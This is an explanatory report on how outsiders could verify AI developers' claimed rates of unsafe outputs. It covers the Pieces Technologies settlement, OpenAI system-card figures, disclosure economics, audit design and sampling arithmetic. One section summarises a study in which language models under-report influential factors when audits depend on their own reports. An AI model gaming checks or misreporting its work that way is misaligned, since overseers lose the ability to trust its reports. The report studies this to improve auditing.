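# Verifying AI developers' self-reported rates of unsafe outputs without full disclosure

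## What a reported defect rate says and what proving it would reveal

AI developers publish figures for how often their systems produce unsafe or incorrect outputs. A hospital-software vendor may advertise how rarely its summaries contain a dangerous error, and a chatbot developer may estimate what share of a new model's replies will break its rules on harassment. Hospitals, regulators and the public can seldom check these figures because the developer holds the records they would need. The developer has reason to keep those records private, since they contain trade secrets and customers' data and an opposing lawyer could use them.

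A specification is a written standard for acceptable outputs, such as a usage policy or a product claim in a brochure. A defect is an output that breaks the specification in a way that affects safety, such as a wrong dose in a medical summary, but not a clumsy sentence. The defect rate is the share of outputs in a stated population and period that are defects. A grader is the person or model that decides whether an output is a defect. An auditor is an outside party that checks a developer's claim against evidence and reports a conclusion.

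The same set of outputs can yield very different rates. Stanford (2026) reported physicians' feedback on 100 hospital summaries drafted with an AI tool called MedAgentBrief. The physicians found omissions (25%), inaccuracies (20%) and hallucinations, which are statements the model made up (2%). One physician rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm because it left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of antibiotics and was taking the new ones as a precaution for something else. Independent reviewers saw no risk in that summary. Nobody reported severe harm. An honest vendor could therefore advertise an error rate of 25%, 20%, 2%, 1% or zero from these summaries, with the choice between 1% and zero depending on whether it accepted the physician's judgement or the reviewers'.

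### The Pieces Technologies case

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes software that drafts running summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. In August 2023, it announced that it had produced more than 1 million summaries for more than 72,000 patients (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It reported a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% and said it guaranteed the rate by contract. Its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said the company was on track for less than 1 such error per million summaries.

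A rate just under 0.1% would mean up to 1,000 severe hallucinations in that first million. If each one involved a different patient, about 1.4% of patients would be affected. The second percentage sounds much worse, though both would describe the same errors. The announcement also compared the company's rate with studies in which as many as 10% of patient records contained serious factual errors. Those studies covered whole records rather than summaries, and different people graded the errors. A bullet point at the top of the announcement dropped the word "severe" and gave the hallucination rate as "<.001". Pieces about the system also mentioned human supervision, so a reader would want to know whether the count included errors that a person caught before the summary reached the ward.

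The later marketing claim, which led to the settlement, was a hundred times lower. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), a law firm's summary of the case, gives it as a severe hallucination rate of "<.001%" and "<1 per 100,000", which are the same number. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* attaches the first figure to "critical" hallucinations and the second to "severe" ones. The hundredfold fall could come from a better product, a narrower meaning of "severe", or a misplaced percent sign, and a buyer who had only the number couldn't tell which. Fierce Healthcare reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement. At the advertised rate, at most about 54 of them would have contained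 a severe hallucination.

On 18 September 2024, the Texas Attorney General's Office announced that it had investigated Pieces and settled with it (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending Pieces their patients' data in real time. The office alleged that the company had made false and misleading statements about accuracy and safety, and described the advertised metrics as "likely inaccurate". It brought the matter under the state's consumer-protection statute, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

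Pieces denied all of it, maintaining in a statement quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* that it "accurately set forth its hallucination rate". Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports its objections in more detail. According to Pieces, the agreement does not mention product safety and concerns only how the company reported hallucinations under an "independently developed risk-classification system". "Independently" seems to mean that Pieces built the system itself, since it also says it spent several years on it. Pieces added that the industry has no common severity scale for hallucinations in hospital summaries.

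Pieces has a point that vendors lack a common scale for grading errors. Abridge, another vendor of AI-written clinical notes, uses its own internal guidelines, which grade an unsupported claim on both how far the transcript of the visit supports it and how severe it is (minimal, moderate or major). The labels alone don't show whether an error that Abridge calls major would count as severe at Pieces. Without a common scale, a vendor has all the more reason to print its own scale next to the rate it reports.

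The settlement requires roughly that. According to WilmerHale, for five years Pieces must either define any metric it uses in marketing and explain how it was calculated, or hire an independent third-party auditor whose findings support the claim. The company also may not misrepresent its accuracy, testing methods or monitoring, or hide financial arrangements with people who endorse its products. It must tell customers what types of data and models it used in training, what limitations it knows of or could reasonably know of, and which misuses make inaccurate outputs more likely. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, adds that the parties filed the agreement with a Texas district court in late August 2024, and that the duties run through 2029 with periodic monitoring by the state. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that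 the state could rescind the agreement on request after one year. Smarter Technologies has since bought Pieces, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas' Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches 'SmarterNotes' Clinical AI Solution*.

The settlement did not produce a better number. The attorney general's release calls the company's figure "likely inaccurate" but gives no measured rate and no count of the summaries that investigators examined. The release also states that Pieces agreed to "accurately disclose the extent of its products' accuracy", but the terms that the lawyers describe are narrower. They require the company to explain whatever metrics it chooses to advertise, not to publish a corrected figure, so if it stops advertising a metric, it has nothing to explain. There was no financial penalty. A hospital that followed the case would have learned only that the state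 doubted the figure and that the company stood by it.

The auditor clause is more relevant to verifying a rate without full disclosure, because it lets an independent check replace publication of the method. The value of that check depends on how independent the auditor is and how much the auditor can see.

### Published rates from a large developer

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models, include rates derived from real usage. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate its harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs.

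This figure is a forecast. OpenAI estimated how the new model would behave on the distribution of conversations people had been having with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. People may write differently to a new model. The estimate also leaves out the other safeguards around the model, so the share of violations that reach users could be lower. OpenAI wrote the policy, controlled access to the conversations and made the estimate. Outsiders can try their own prompts on the model and judge the replies against the policy, but they can't sample the conversations behind the figure, so they can't test its precision. The last two decimal places amount to 3.4 violations per 100,000 outputs, more than three times the entire rate that Pieces advertised.

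The reported rate depends heavily on which prompts are counted. OpenAI also tests its models on prompts chosen for their difficulty, and in the card for GPT-5.5, a later model, it lists harassment scores from 0.706 to 0.822 across the models compared. Read as pass rates, those scores mean that between 18% and 29% of responses failed, several hundred times the rate that OpenAI estimated for GPT-5.4 Thinking on ordinary traffic. These rates don't contradict each other, because the tests differ from ordinary use. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI warns that error rates on its hard prompts "are not representative of average production traffic", and it explains elsewhere that it runs these tests without system-level safeguards. But a critic could still quote only the test failure rate, or a marketing department only the production estimate, without misquoting OpenAI.

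The GPT-5.5 card also has a footnote about a score of 0.868 in the hate category. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. Such translations do not violate its policies, so the grading had counted acceptable outputs as failures. Readers know this only because OpenAI investigated the score and chose to report what it found.

OpenAI's figure for mental-health conversations is a relative reduction. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update to ChatGPT's default model, on which the company worked with more than 170 mental-health experts, reduced responses that fall short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. A companion post reports improvement in production traffic, in automated tests and in tests graded by independent mental-health clinicians. The clinicians' involvement is a strength, but readers can't work out a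 defect rate from a relative reduction without knowing the starting level. If 1 response in 100 fell short before the update, between 2 and 3.5 in 1,000 fall short after it; if 30 in 100 fell short before, between 6 and 10.5 in 100 still do. The remaining 20 to 35% is a share of the earlier failures, though heise online's *ChatGPT* took the figure to mean that more than 20% of all responses still miss the standard.

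The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports absolute rates from tests, with compliance rising from 27 to 92% on psychosis-related prompts and from 77 to 91% on suicide-related ones. Failures therefore fell by 89% in the first group and 61% in the second. Both reductions are outside the 65 to 80% range, which would be expected if that range describes live traffic and these figures describe test prompts.

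OpenAI also uses more than one standard. For its mental-health test set, it counts a response as a failure if it contains disallowed content in a conversation where the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The addendum sets a higher standard for desired behaviour, which includes guiding people towards real-world support. A reply that contains nothing disallowed but doesn't point a person in crisis to help would presumably pass the first standard and fail the second. An outsider can write test conversations, send them to today's ChatGPT and have clinicians grade the replies. This would fairly test current behaviour but wouldn't measure the size of the improvement, which depends on how the old version behaved with real users.

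Readers also need to know which behaviours a category such as "deception" covers before they can make much of its reported rate. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking for deceptive behaviour include one called "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" and another called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Many people would not consider a needless request for confirmation deceptive.

### What proof would take and what it would expose

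Suppose a developer serves 10 million responses a month and claims fewer than 1 severe defect per 100,000. To state the claim properly, it specifies the population, what counts as a severe defect, and the grader. The population is every response delivered to a customer in a calendar month. A severe defect is one that could lead to serious injury for someone who trusts the response. The grader is a model the developer runs, and the developer's staff review whatever the model flags. The claim then amounts to fewer than 100 severe defects a month.

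The developer's customers cannot check this claim from their own experience. Suppose the true number of severe defects is 1,000 a month, ten times the claimed limit. A customer that receives 2,000 responses a month would see a severe defect about once every five months, compared with at most once every fifty months if the claim were true, and would have to recognise it. The evidence therefore has to come from the developer, and revealing each piece of it has a drawback for the developer.

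| Evidence | What it would help settle | What its release could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of responses | How many defects occurred | Customers' confidential data, material for lawsuits, training data for rivals |
| Prompts, including the developer's standing instructions to the model | Whether a response was wrong in its context | Customers' confidential data, and instructions that a rival can copy |
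| The model | Whether the model that the developer tested is the one that customers used | A copy of the product |
| The grader and its instructions | What counted as severe, and how often the grader errs | A copy of the grading tool, and hints on how to get past it |
| Usage volume | The denominator of the rate | Knowledge of sales and of who the large customers are |

Of the harms that disclosure could cause, developers of general models have most reason to fear imitation. A rival that obtained the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the product without having paid to develop it. Bulk logs would help a rival less, but it could still train its own model on them. The grader is valuable too. Pieces says it spent years on its classification system, and a competitor could quickly adopt a published version. The settlement requires Pieces to disclose less than that.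 A buyer can understand the reported rate from its definition and method of calculation, without access to the classification system.

Breaching customers' confidentiality harms people other than the developer. In the Pieces case, the logs were summaries of hospital patients, and a grader can find an error in a summary only by comparing it with the patient's record, so a full public proof would have exposed both. A developer can choose to disclose its own secrets but not a patient's. OpenAI uses deidentified traffic for its representative estimates, citing its privacy policy. Deidentification helps, but it could remove the detail that shows a response is dangerous, such as an age or a rare diagnosis.

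Lawsuits are a real risk for developers. The Texas attorney general's office sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 October 2026, as Brewer (2026) reports in *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The state alleges that the company misled the public about ChatGPT's risks, and it sued under the consumer-protection statute used in the Pieces investigation, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. OpenAI responded that it has continually worked with experts to improve ChatGPT and build safeguards. Eight other states sued in the same month and Florida had sued in June, according to UA.News' *Texas Attorney General Paxton sues OpenAI and Altman*, which relays a report by The Hill. Florida alleges that OpenAI promoted a product it knew could harm consumers. In such a case, a file of defects that the company's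 own grader had flagged would be evidence of what the company knew. Even a developer that keeps its promise could be sued. If the invented developer has 90 severe defects in a month, its claim is true, but its logs still identify up to 90 people with a possible grievance.

Lost sales are harder to assess because they can happen in several ways. A rival could use usage figures broken down by customer to see whom to approach and how much business is at stake. Total volume is often already public, and Pieces has announced its own in press releases. A developer can also lose sales when buyers misread an honest figure. A buyer who compared OpenAI's rate of 47 per 100,000 with Pieces' rate of less than 1 per 100,000 might conclude that OpenAI's product is dozens of times more dangerous, although OpenAI's rate counts breaches of a harassment policy and Pieces' rate counts severe errors in medical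 summaries. This is a reason to publish the definition along with the rate.

The developer can also lose sales because the rate is bad and buyers now know it. This embarrassment doesn't justify secrecy, since the purpose of a rate is to inform buyers. One way to distinguish it from the other harms is to ask whether the harm would remain if the result were good. The embarrassment would disappear, but a month of flawless logs would still contain as many patients' names as a month of bad ones, and a rival could learn at least as much from it. Litigation is harder to classify because a worse result does lead to more claims, but the case of the 90 people above shows that some of the exposure remains even when the developer told the truth.

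Most of the legitimate concerns about disclosure come from releasing the evidence rather than the result. Evaluators and developers dispute how much supporting detail a published report may contain. But a developer can publish the rate, along with its population, period, severity scale and grader, without revealing any patient's name or model weights. The hypothetical developer could even leave out its monthly volume.

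## When a developer gains by staying silent or understating the rate

A developer that could safely publish its defect rate may still not want to. If the rate is bad, the developer could say nothing and hope that buyers assume its product is average, or it could understate the rate. Economists have studied both strategies for more than forty years, mostly among ordinary sellers.

### Why buyers should treat silence as bad news

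Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argues that a seller shouldn't gain by staying silent, using the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may withhold information but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because with even three apples he could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. He therefore does best to state the true number.

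The same reasoning applies to defect rates. The developer with the lowest rate publishes it so that buyers don't mistake it for an average one. The developers that are still silent are now worse on average, so the best of them gains by publishing too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing. Grossman showed that the result holds even for a single seller whose customers will never deal with him again, so it doesn't matter that only a few companies build the leading AI models.

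Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide any of his data but can't falsify it. In his model, if buyers can take in only some of the data, the salesman reports the most favourable items, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst item he reported. If a developer ran 40 safety tests and published 10, a careful reader would make the same assumption about the other 30, but only if the reader knew about them.

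The argument requires that sellers lose nothing by disclosing, that they tell the truth, that buyers can verify what they hear, and that buyers know the seller has the information. In Milgrom's model, buyers can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." AI developers meet few of these conditions. Disclosure can expose their trade secrets and lead to lawsuits. Laws against deceptive advertising forbid false rates, but someone has to detect them. A rate of "severe" errors is hard to verify without a published severity scale, like the claim of the doctor in Grossman's example who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. Buyers also often don't know what a developer has measured. OpenAI's published estimate for harassment shows that it can make such estimates from real usage, but a small vendor that has never published a rate may not have one.

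Buyers can make up for some of this by refusing to act on claims they can't check. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) simulated this with two AI agents, a trader and a risk manager that rejected borderline trades unless they came with checkable claims. Approvals of legitimate borderline trades collapsed when the trader could submit only the trade itself, and recovered when it could attach structured claims about intent and risk. The risk manager approved few bad trades at any level of auditing, so the simulation is better evidence for the value of checkable claims than for how much auditing deters lies. A hospital could similarly ignore any advertised error rate unless it comes with a definition and an auditor's report.

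### When disclosure is costly

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. In his model, publishing information costs a firm something because competitors and others can use it against the firm (Zhu 2015, *Discretionary Disclosure*, lecture slides). The firm publishes only news above a threshold, which rises with the cost. Verrecchia used a bell-shaped distribution of values, but the arithmetic is easier if quality is spread evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best).

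Suppose buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and publishing costs c. Sellers with quality below a threshold t stay silent, so their average quality is t/2, and buyers pay t/2 for a silent seller's product. A seller at the threshold earns t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent. These are equal when t = 2c.

If the cost c is 0.2, every seller below 0.4 stays silent. If c is 0.05, only those below 0.1 do. If c is zero, everyone except the very worst publishes, as Grossman and Milgrom found. If c is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

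A good argument for confidential checks is that they could lead more developers to publish their rates. If publishing costs 0.2, a developer with a quality of 0.3 would earn 0.1 by publishing and 0.2 by staying silent, so it stays silent even though buyers undervalue it. If an auditor could inspect the logs privately and publish only the rate, the cost might fall to 0.05. The developer would then earn 0.25 by publishing and 0.05 by staying silent. Every developer with a quality between 0.1 and 0.4 would publish for the same reason, without a law requiring it.

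Silence is ambiguous as long as disclosure is costly. At a cost of 0.2, a silent developer could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. Zhu notes that traders can't tell whether a firm is withholding bad news or good news that doesn't justify the cost of disclosing it. It is therefore too harsh to assume that every silent developer has the worst possible rate. But cost becomes a weaker excuse for silence as confidential checking gets cheaper. At a cost of 0.05, a silent developer must be in the bottom tenth.

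In Verrecchia's basic model, disclosure costs the same whether the results are good or bad. That seems about right for trade secrets but not for lawsuits, which are more likely when the results are bad. If a developer also faces a litigation cost that rises from zero for the best quality to 0.1 for the worst, and its other costs are 0.05, the quality below which it stays silent rises from 0.1 to 0.25. A confidential inspection that protects trade secrets but leaves the findings open to plaintiffs would therefore persuade fewer developers to disclose than one that protects both.

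According to Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, Verrecchia later showed that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a firm more. Zhu suggests that disclosure costs may fall over time, which could help explain why firms report some accounting figures late. Zhu also suggests that managers may delay bad news in the hope that good news will offset it. A developer could similarly wait to publish a model's defect rate until it has retired the model, when the figure is of little use to buyers.

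Grossman also considered products whose quality is too costly to describe or verify. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built but can tell when it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can replace a statement about quality. Buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. Pieces said that it guaranteed its hallucination rate by contract. That guarantee could work like a warranty if it paid out on errors that hospitals could observe.

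Suppose the developer with 10 million responses a month promised customers $100,000 for each severe defect they found. If it had at most 100 a month, as it claims, it would pay up to $10 million. If it had 1,000, it would owe up to $100 million and have good reason not to make the promise. Making the promise would therefore support its claim without anyone needing to see its logs. But customers have to notice the defects. If they noticed only one in ten, the developer with 1,000 defects would also pay just $10 million. Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, but the number of errors a hospital finds depends on how carefully its staff read the summaries.

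### When a false rate pays

These models assume that sellers can hide the truth but can't lie, so they don't cover advertising a false figure, which is what the Texas attorney general accused Pieces of doing.

Suppose a developer gains G in extra sales by publishing a rate below the true one. An auditor checks the claim with probability p, and an audit detects the lie with probability d, in which case the developer pays a penalty F but keeps its gain. The expected penalty is p·d·F, so the developer can't expect to profit from lying if p·d·F ≥ G. With a gain of $50 million, a 10% chance of an audit and a 50% chance that an audit detects the lie, the developer has a 5% chance of paying the penalty, so the penalty must be at least $1 billion.

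Taking away a liar's gain on detection lowers the required penalty only slightly when detection is unlikely. Under Bańka and Chudziak's condition for this case, if an honest report and a false one cost the same to prepare, the penalty in this example falls from $1 billion to $950 million. Forfeiture makes more difference when detection is likely, halving the penalty from $100 million to $50 million at a 50% chance of detection.

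A small vendor could never pay $1 billion. A company worth $100 million can lose roughly that much at most, so deterring a lie that would gain it $50 million requires at least a 50% chance of detection. The Pieces settlement carried no financial penalty, so F and therefore p·d·F were zero, although bad publicity presumably does some harm.

Raising the chance of an audit is more practical with AI developers than with most groups that authorities inspect. There are only a handful of developers, so an auditor could examine all of them every year, which a tax authority can't do with taxpayers. If an audit is certain and has a 50% chance of detecting the lie, the necessary penalty falls from $1 billion to $100 million. If the chance of detection is 90%, the penalty falls to about $56 million. Most of the difficulty is then in raising d, the chance that an audit detects the lie, which depends on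 how many outputs the auditor checks, how well it grades them and whether it has the real records.

Regulators could also make the problem worse by punishing high rates. Suppose they fined any developer $200 million for exceeding a maximum defect rate. By understating its rate, a developer over the limit would gain $50 million in sales and avoid the $200 million fine, for a total benefit of $250 million. With the original 5% chance of detection, the penalty for lying would have to rise from $1 billion to $5 billion to offset that benefit.

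### Which reports to audit

Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) began a line of research on when to pay for an audit. In his model, a lender can't see how much a borrower's business has earned without paying for an inspection. If the repayment depended on reported profits, the borrower would always report low ones. Townsend's solution resembles an ordinary loan, in which the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender inspects only if the borrower claims to be unable to repay it.

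The lender audits the claim that a dishonest borrower would want to make. A dishonest developer would want to claim a very low defect rate, so the lowest published figures deserve the closest checks, especially when they appear in advertising. The developer with the worst figure has little reason to have invented it.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies how to spread audits over a large population, such as applicants for welfare benefits. The auditor announces how often it will check each type of claim, and the applicants then decide whether to lie. In one example, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and an applicant caught falsely making the high claim loses 4. Lying therefore gains an applicant 1 but risks 4. Everyone who qualifies only for the low claim will lie if the auditor checks fewer than a quarter of high claims, and tell the truth if it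 checks even slightly more than a quarter. Checking low claims achieves nothing. Doubling the penalty to 8 would lower the necessary share to one-eighth.

An audit budget that is slightly too small can therefore fail completely. With 100 applicants and 20 audits, every applicant could make the high claim. Each would then have a 20% chance of being audited, and liars would gain by lying. Each additional liar lowers the others' chance of an audit. With 26 audits, they would no longer gain by lying.

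Das and colleagues assume a population so large that no applicant's claim affects the overall pattern of reports. This doesn't hold for AI developers, since one company's report could be a large share of the total. They also assume that everyone believes the auditor's announced plan, which is plausible if a law or contract fixes the plan but less so if the auditor can quietly skip checks to save money.

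Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, explain why the timing of an audit matters. A planner who audits before granting a benefit can refuse it to a liar. If the audit comes later, the liar already has the benefit, and the planner has fewer ways to punish the lie. For example, a hospital that audits a vendor before signing can walk away, but if it waits until after deployment, it may have to argue for a refund.

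Their own model concerns a planner who repeatedly awards something to one of several participants and can punish dishonesty only by changing later awards. The number of audits needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 100 rounds to 10,000 would roughly double it. It grows much faster with the number of participants, so the mechanism would suit a government that buys repeatedly from a few AI developers. However, the model assumes that the odds behind each participant's private information stay fixed from round to round, and a developer's defect rate can change with every new AI model.

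Even if an auditor can visit every developer, it can't check every output, so it still has to choose what to examine at each company. If it mainly checks the problems that the developer has reported, it can give the developer a reason to report fewer. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen, though it studies language models rather than companies. The researchers ask a model how much each part of a question influenced its answer, then change some parts to see whether the answer changes. Their tests are noisy, so even an honest report loses points when they check it. If they mostly check the parts that the model calls important, the model can avoid losing points by calling a part unimportant.

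In a simulation, an agent that maximised its score reported 36.9% of the parts as having no influence when the checks depended on its own report. A bonus for each reported part made it exaggerate parts that had no influence. When the checks didn't depend on the report, it was always truthful. Making just 10% of the checks independent of the report restored about 98% truthful reporting. Five commercial language models also followed these incentives when given the payoffs, but did so much less when they had to work out the payoffs themselves, which a company would probably do.

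An AI developer could face the same incentive. Suppose a medical vendor reports its medication errors but leaves out missed allergies. An auditor who checks only the medication errors will never find the omission. By reporting those errors, the vendor also exposes itself to arguments over grading, like the one between the physician and the reviewers in the Stanford study. The remedy is to check some outputs at random, whatever the developer reported. But the 10% figure comes from a setting with a few parts per question, and severe defects in AI outputs may be far rarer. If an auditor reserved 100 of 1,000 checks for random outputs, and 1 output in 10,000 had a severe defect, those 100 checks would have about a 1% chance of finding one. Zhang and colleagues suggest weighting the reserved checks towards factors that are critical to safety or often under-reported, which would help.

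### Penalties that discourage looking for defects

Penalties can also discourage developers from measuring their defects. A developer that never measures them has no record of them for a regulator or plaintiff to find, and it can truthfully say it doesn't know its rate.

Mandatory disclosure alone can have this effect. On the scale from 0 to 1, buyers would pay 0.5 for a product of unknown quality. A developer that must publish whatever it finds will sometimes earn more than 0.5 and sometimes less, but still 0.5 on average. Testing therefore doesn't raise the expected price, and the developer has to pay for it. A penalty for known defects lowers the expected return from testing further. Testing may still be worth the cost if it helps the developer fix the product, but that benefit could be too small or too slow to matter to a company in a hurry.

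One reply is to require developers to measure their rates as well as disclose them. Requiring measurement also makes silence more informative. Suppose disclosure is free but voluntary, and buyers think there is an even chance that a developer has measured its rate. Silent developers are then a mix of those that don't know their quality and those that know it is bad. With the threshold calculated as before, developers that have measured a quality below about 0.41 can stay silent, and buyers cannot tell them from developers that haven't measured. If buyers are 90% sure that a developer has measured, the threshold falls to about 0.24, and if they are certain, it falls to zero.

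A duty to measure is also easier to enforce than a duty to report an accurate rate, because an auditor can confirm that a testing programme exists without recalculating the rate. But a developer could comply with a tiny sample or a grader that misses most defects, so the duty needs minimum standards for both. The disclosure duty in the Pieces settlement covers limitations that the company could reasonably know of, so not testing for them would be a weak defence.

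The other main reply is to treat developers who report their own violations more leniently. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) explains how to do this without losing much deterrence. The authorities set the penalty for confessing just below the expected penalty for staying silent. They then don't need to investigate those who confess, and violators who confess face a certain, smaller penalty instead of a small risk of a huge one.

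In the earlier example, a developer that made a false claim faced a 5% chance of a $1 billion penalty, or $50 million on average. It would confess if doing so cost $49 million. If it had also made $1 million from the lie, the authorities could offset that gain by raising the full penalty to $1.02 billion and the penalty for confessing to $50 million. Staying silent would then cost $51 million on average, so the developer would still confess, and the extra $1 million it paid would cancel its gain.

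The offer has to expire before an audit begins. Otherwise the developer could wait and confess only if the auditor chose it, which happens 10% of the time. Its expected cost would then fall to $5 million, making the $50 million lie profitable again.

Leniency should also depend on what the developer is reporting. A company that discovers an unexpected defect, reports it promptly and corrects its published rate could reasonably pay nothing, since the aim is to encourage companies to look for defects. Treating a company that knowingly advertised a false rate the same way would let it keep the profits from the lie. A regulator's leniency also may not protect a developer from private lawsuits, where plaintiffs could use the developer's report against it.

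## How many outputs an auditor must check

When defects are rare, an auditor must check many outputs, and even more if the audit must also be fair to honest developers. Take again the developer that serves 10 million responses a month and claims fewer than 1 severe defect per 100,000. Suppose for now that its auditor can sample responses at random from complete records and recognises every defect it sees, though neither is easy in practice.

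### A sample with no defects

If a share p of outputs are defects, the chance that n randomly drawn outputs are all acceptable is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants n large enough that a developer at the claimed limit would pass by luck at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 with p = 0.00001 gives n = 299,572. A useful approximation is n ≈ 3/p.

So if the auditor checks 300,000 outputs and finds no severe defect, it can support the claim at 95% confidence. This means that a developer whose rate was at or above the limit would have produced such a clean sample no more than 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. Small studies can support only weak claims about rare harm. Stanford's physicians reported no severe harm in 100 summaries, which by the same approximation supports only a claim that the rate is below about 3%.

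The population size hardly affects how many responses the auditor must check. If the auditor only wants to know about one month's 10 million responses, the required number falls from 299,572 to about 295,000. It would be about the same for a month with a billion responses.

A developer can fail this test even when its claim is true. If its true rate is 0.5 severe defects per 100,000 outputs, half the claimed limit, a sample of 300,000 will contain 1.5 on average. It will contain at least one, and so fail the developer, 78% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, the developer would need a true rate about 58 times lower than the limit it claims.

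### Allowing some defects

The auditor can make the test fairer by checking more outputs and allowing a few unsafe ones. Manufacturers do this with acceptance plans, which set a sample size n and a maximum number of defects c. In a large random sample with a low defect rate p, the number of defects approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = n·p, so the chance of finding exactly k defects is about e^(−m)·m^k/k!.

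Suppose an auditor wants at most a 5% chance of passing a developer whose rate of severe defects is at the limit of 1 per 100,000, and at most a 5% chance of failing one at half the limit. The smallest plan that meets both conditions is to check about 3.14 million outputs and accept the developer's claim if no more than 22 are severe defects. On average, a sample of that size would contain 31 severe defects for a developer at the limit and 16 for one at half the limit. Allowing only 21 defects doesn't work, because the first condition would require at least 3.02 million outputs and the second no more than 2.98 million. With 22 allowed, any sample between about 3,141,500 and 3,143,900 outputs meets both conditions.

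The table gives the chance that a developer passes under this plan, the zero-defect test and a plan in between.

| True severe defects per 100,000 | 300,000 checked, none allowed | 630,000 checked, up to 2 allowed | 3.14 million checked, up to 22 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74% | 97% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 39% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 9% | 12% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A developer whose true rate is just under its limit will struggle to prove that under any of these plans. For a limit p₁ and a true rate p₀, an auditor must check roughly 2.7/(√p₁ − √p₀)² outputs to hold both errors to 5%. With a limit of 1 per 100,000 and a true rate of 0.8 per 100,000, that is about 24 million, more than two months of this developer's output.

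Checking 3.14 million of a single month's 10 million responses would also mean reading almost a third of them. If the auditor makes claims only about that month, it needs about 2.4 million instead, because a sample that large covers much of the month and leaves less to estimate. At two minutes per output, the zero-defect test takes 10,000 hours and checking 3.14 million outputs takes about 105,000, or more than 50 years of full-time work for one person. In either case, a model would have to do most of the grading, and its mistakes would affect the count of unsafe outputs.

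The developer could greatly reduce the number of outputs the auditor must check by advertising a higher limit. If its true rate is 0.5 per 100,000 and it claims "under 5 per 100,000", the auditor needs only about 126,000 outputs and can allow up to 2 defects. A buyer may well prefer this weaker claim, once verified, to a stricter one that is impractical to check.

Catching a large lie also takes far fewer outputs than confirming a true claim. Suppose a developer claims at most 1 severe defect per 100,000 outputs, and the auditor checks 100,000 outputs and investigates if it finds 4 or more. If the true rate were ten times the limit, the sample would contain 10 severe defects on average, and the auditor would catch the developer 99% of the time. A developer exactly at the limit would trigger an investigation only 2% of the time. Checking 100,000 outputs would therefore be plenty to deter large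 lies, but certifying the rate takes millions.

### Ways to check fewer outputs

An auditor can check fewer outputs by dividing them into groups, or strata, and sampling more heavily from groups where defects are common. If group h makes up a share W_h of all outputs and its sample has a defect rate r_h, the estimated overall rate is the sum of W_h·r_h. The variance of that estimate is the sum of W_h²·p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h, where p_h is the group's true defect rate and n_h is the number of its outputs checked. For a fixed total sample, the variance is lowest when each n_h is proportional to W_h·√(p_h(1 − p_h)).

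For example, suppose the developer had 50 severe defects in a month, 45 among 1 million responses about medication and 5 among the other 9 million. The formula then takes half the sample from each group. With 1.08 million outputs, the auditor would estimate the rate as precisely as with 3 million drawn at random from the whole month. Sampling each group in proportion to its size would barely reduce the number of outputs needed.

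The saving depends on knowing where the defects are. If an auditor is confident that the 9 million other responses are safe, checks only 10,000 of them and finds no defects, the rate in that group could still be as high as 3 per 10,000, or 2,700 severe defects.

A classifier can sort outputs into suspicious and unsuspicious groups so that the auditor can check a larger share of the suspicious ones. To correct for this uneven sampling, the auditor counts each defect found as 1/q defects, where q is the probability that the output was selected. The sum is an unbiased estimate of the total number of defects, as long as every output had some chance of selection.

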